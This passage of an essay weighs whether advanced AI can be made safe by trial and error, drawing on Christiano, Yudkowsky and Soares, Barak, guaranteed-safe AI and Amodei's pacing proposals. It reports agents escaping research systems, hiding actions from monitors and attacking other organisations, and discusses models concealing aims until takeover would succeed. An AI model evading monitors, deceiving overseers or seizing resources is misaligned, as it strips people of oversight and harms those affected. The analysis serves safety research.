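Finding faults also requires some exposure. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in its own services and in open-source software that others use. OpenAI fixed them or reported them to the software's maintainers. It also said it had found no route to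 the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A developer who relied on written arguments alone would probably have missed many of these weaknesses.

In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several more weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

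But exposure has not always been limited. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. As with any pilot, the method keeps losses small only if the harm stays inside it and someone acts on the early signs. In July, the harm spread to Hugging Face, and nobody had acted on the warning from May. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems in September revealed the same kind of weakness, and the main loss was 11 days of training.

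## Can very capable AI be made safe by trial and error?

In 2021, Paul Christiano described conditions under which trial and error is enough to keep a learned system behaving as intended. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. In such a situation, they care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model.

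These conditions make distribution shift much less dangerous. If the world changes, the model makes poor decisions until developers retrain it on the new cases, but no short run of decisions can do much harm. Developers also don't have to foresee unusual cases, since the model can learn from them as they occur.

Christiano's formal goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a model that does what people want, to around

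ρ × k × √T,

where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from a given case. The formula leaves out a constant factor.

Advertising meets this standard easily. Suppose a site earns $2 million a day and retrains its model every hour, and each hour's traffic counts as one decision. Then k is 1 and ρ is about $83,000, the revenue from a whole hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the formula gives about $7.8 million, or 1% of revenue, and over ten years the share falls to 0.3%. If one bad hour could do $10 billion of damage, the formula would give $940 billion for the year, a figure too large to offer any protection.

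Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for gradient descent when the loss function is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly, based on experiments rather than proof. The developer also needs a training score that reflects the real cost of each decision. Christiano concedes that nobody can calculate such a score when the consequences take years to appear, as they may with social media feeds.

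He offers the low-stakes setting as a subproblem. By assuming that sudden catastrophes can't happen, researchers can concentrate on finding a good training objective and leave catastrophes for separate work. He doesn't claim that advanced AI will meet this assumption, which requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. A failing model that could do either might disable the retraining meant to correct it.

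An AI agent working on its developer's computers might be able to interfere with its training, which an advertising model has no means of doing. Christiano adds that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong. If big changes happened only through thousands of small steps that people couldn't understand, their situation could deteriorate without any single decision looking serious.

### A first failure that is also the last

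Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think trial and error won't make the most capable systems safe. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, explains their main objection to trial and error. Developers have to align an AI (make it reliably pursue the aims they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them, and the alignment has to hold afterwards, in conditions that nobody could test safely.

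Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, whom someone wants to make dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat Bob up and take the job away. He would have a dictator's real options only once he controlled the army. Similarly, an AI that can't take over has a reason to behave well that may disappear once it can.

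Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on Earth, but they can't bring the probe back to repair a fault that appears only in flight. Some probes succeed on the first attempt, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to robust tools and strongly predictive theories. They think AI research has nothing comparable.

Their other comparison is with nuclear reactors. In a uranium reactor, fission releases most neutrons immediately and well under 1% of them after a delay, typically of seconds. As long as the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons to keep growing, operators have time to respond. If the reaction becomes only slightly stronger, it can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. A gradual increase in the reaction's strength can therefore abruptly shorten the time available for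 correction. People can still work safely near this threshold because physicists can measure the reaction's strength and calculate the threshold in advance, but nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent for AI.

The first serious failure would be final only if conditions changed so much that earlier tests became a poor guide, the fault stayed hidden until then, and people could not recover afterwards.

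In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues that even if progress is gradual, at some point conditions change from ones where people can learn from a failure to ones where a failure kills them. One reader replied that two environments can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is a fair reply to the abstract argument, but it is weaker if the AI, unlike an ordinary machine, can tell the two environments apart and gains by behaving differently in them.

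Developers can learn much less from a clean record if a fault could stay hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line of models has a 50% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of being dangerous in a way that each generation has a 30% chance of revealing, and a 10% chance of being dangerous but behaving perfectly until misbehaving would succeed. After ten generations without an incident, the chance that the models are dangerous has fallen from 50% to 18%. Nearly all of the remaining risk is that the models are hiding their aims, so no number of further clean generations can bring the total below about 17%.

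Recovery is the least certain of the three. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If an attempt failed and people survived, developers could learn from it as they do from other accidents.

The argument leads its supporters to drastic policies. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips, under treaties backed by the threat of bombing data centres. These policies are understandable, according to the review, if there might be no "warning shot" before superintelligence. If there will be several warning shots, adopting the policies would mean giving up most of AI's benefits to avoid a danger that people could have handled with less sacrifice.

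### Learning from each release

OpenAI has long defended the opposite approach, which it calls iterative deployment: releasing a series of ever more capable systems and learning from how people use and misuse each one. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand and adapt. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap. OpenAI now sees such AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

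Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that Yudkowsky and Soares draw a hard line between present AI and superintelligence, when the reality is much more continuous. In their book's story, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment method would work before such a run and fail completely after it.

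Barak also responds to the story of Bob. He argues that there will be many generations of Bob, who first do an intern's work, then a senior employee's, and perhaps eventually a mayor's. The book's scenario would require every generation to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in its ordinary work. A model would have to have takeover as its only goal, identify with its successors and wait for one of them to act. Barak thinks a tendency to act covertly is much more likely to grow or shrink gradually, so developers would see failures of increasing size.

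Barak's argument is a good one against a single leap, but it assumes that models get better at hiding at about the same rate as they get better at everything else. A model that isn't perfect at deception in general could still behave well in tests just by recognising that misbehaving now would gain it nothing, which may be a fairly easy inference. The argument works better for models with many different aims, since some of those would be worth pursuing early.

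Barak accepts that if AI were deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure and all of it suddenly turned malicious, it could do unlimited damage, possibly including extinction. He also accepts that people might see the earlier failures and explain them away. In that case, he says, humanity would have had many chances and missed them all. OpenAI's failure to act on its warnings before the Hugging Face breach is a small example of this.

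### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of predictive optimisation, expect society to have plenty of time for correction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" in their sense. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan separates the invention of methods from the development of products and their spread through society. He points out in *AI as Normal Technology* that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

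According to a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in safety-critical areas lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. On this view, the cost of error partly protects people from errors. A hospital whose patients could die from a mistake asks for evidence before it lets AI make a decision, and this caution gives people time to find the faults.

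Earlier cases give the claim mixed support. Waymo's cars drove for years with trained operators before carrying the public without them, which fits the claim well. But hospitals widely adopted Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had checked it. Caution seems to depend on whether buyers can see the errors and bear the consequences.

Slow adoption also offers little protection from a developer's own use of its models, as the Hugging Face breach showed. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, without waiting for a hospital to adopt it or a regulator to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may hold for most of the economy but not for the few organisations where the riskiest systems first run.

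### Proving safety in advance

A third position is that developers should stop relying on tests for the most dangerous systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI and its partners evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model that testers couldn't find without breaking a cipher. The paper compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

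"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for developers to supply a numerical guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct.

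Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it must never hit a person while it is moving. In the world model, the robot and people move at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot stops within half a second of a command, so the robot and a person each cover at most 1 metre while it brakes. If the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 2 metres, the verifier can prove that it will stop before any contact. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network that plans the robot's route, because the braking rule overrides the network.

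The world model in this example allows people every possible movement up to a speed limit, rather than predicting where they will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour this way because an accurate model of a person would itself be a very advanced AI. But the guarantee holds only if nobody moves faster than the limit. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres while the robot brakes, and the robot may hit them even though the proof contains no mistake. The guarantee also requires the sensors to detect everyone immediately.

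A specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is far harder to write. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible specifications from none to a formal account of everything humans might want in every context, and most current work is near the lower end.

### Modelling the world

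"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks approaches to world modelling. At the lowest level, the developer has no world model and relies on assumptions implicit in the training data. At the next level, the developer uses a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels use models of cause and effect that experts have audited, and then models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The most demanding approach needs no world model because the specification covers every possible world. Engineers can write good models by hand for aircraft controls, but probably not for the economy or an ecosystem.

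An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for this. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A plan of n steps that is safe according to the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9% for a plan of 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. To keep it at 99.9% for a million steps, ε has to be one in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that from observations alone would take 3 billion steps without an error, the same number as for flight software. Developers therefore still have to measure a tiny error rate, but in the world model instead of the AI. This is an improvement, because they can check a world model's predictions in harmless situations and support the model with established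 science.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This reply is less convincing. An AI could succeed by adjusting its plan whenever something went wrong, without accurately modelling every step in advance. It also needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might follow. And even if the AI's neural network contains an accurate model, a verifier can't use that model unless someone can interpret it.

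Their final reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is true, and it may be the best reason to build one even when the resulting guarantee is weak.

Researchers have not yet solved the difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but describes world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and also build a simpler symbolic version that software can check. It cites results on parts of this scheme, such as measuring how much accuracy the simpler version loses. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't make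 a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way a system carries out its plans.

The largest practical attempt has become more modest. The British government's research agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, under David Dalrymple, to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks actions and allows only those proven safe. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

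*Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, describes the programme's position in May 2026. The programme has moved £18 million from training models to building tools for mathematical proof, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. It now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall, proven to work correctly, that would protect internet-connected power grids and water systems.

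A firewall is a sensible choice because most of what affects it is software, which engineers can describe exactly. Success would make attacks by AI agents less damaging, and so make other people's trial and error safer. It wouldn't show that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of the agents themselves.

### The argument over pace

Christiano's formula also shows why the speed of progress matters. The damage done before correction depends on ρ × k, the harm a decision can do multiplied by the delay in learning from it. Barak estimates from METR's measurements that the length of the tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. If possible harm grew at the same rate, which nobody has established, developers would have to cut the delay by three quarters each year to keep the potential damage from growing.

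In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

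Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument for trial and error with more time between trials, so, like Barak's, it depends on lessons from weaker systems applying to stronger ones.

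The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who all lead rival companies, supported a slowdown. However, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected one, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

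*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop later ones. The wait would give the company time to find a fault before the model could influence its successors. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

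Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would add in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
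| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Even the longer waiting period would provide less than half of the shorter extension Amodei wanted, so on these figures most of his extra year would have to come from something else. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, with slow development only if the talks fail.

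In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful operation can make AI safe. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. This is a serious gap, because a commitment to stop means little without a description of the evidence that would trigger it.

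### Evidence that would favour each side

If Barak is right, dangerous tendencies will show up in weaker models before they can do great harm, and a correction that works on several generations will keep working on larger ones. The best evidence for this would be an accurate forecast published in advance. Researchers could use small models to predict how often a much larger one will deceive its users after a particular correction, then train the larger model and check. A series of accurate forecasts would support iterative deployment much more strongly than an absence of disasters.

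One reader of Barak's post proposed a different test, that a model should almost never fail safety tasks already within its abilities, such as not deleting a whole codebase. Models in 2026 clearly don't pass it. Another reader warned against treating a falling failure rate as progress in itself. If developers remove only the failures they can see, the measured rate falls whether or not the underlying tendency has changed.

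Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if models behaved well when they appeared to be under observation and badly when they didn't, or if a correction worked for several generations and then suddenly stopped working. The Hugging Face incident was a visible, survivable failure of the kind Barak expects, but it involved agents pursuing a test score, so it provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would wait for a better opportunity.

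Developers can test directly whether they would notice a model's hidden aims. One team trains models to misbehave only in rare conditions, and another team, which doesn't know the conditions, tries to find out what is wrong. Even if the second team finds the flaw in each of 20 models, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%, and a flaw that arises naturally may be harder to find than a planted one. Repeated misses would be stronger evidence than repeated successes, and would mean that a clean record from that team's tests gives little protection, however many generations of models it covers.

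The relevant measurement for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is how long institutions wait before letting agents take high-stakes actions without review, and whether AI companies wait as long with the agents they use themselves. The case for guarantees would be much stronger if someone proved a useful limit on the harm an agent could do when dealing with people over the open internet, and the agent then stayed within that limit in practice.
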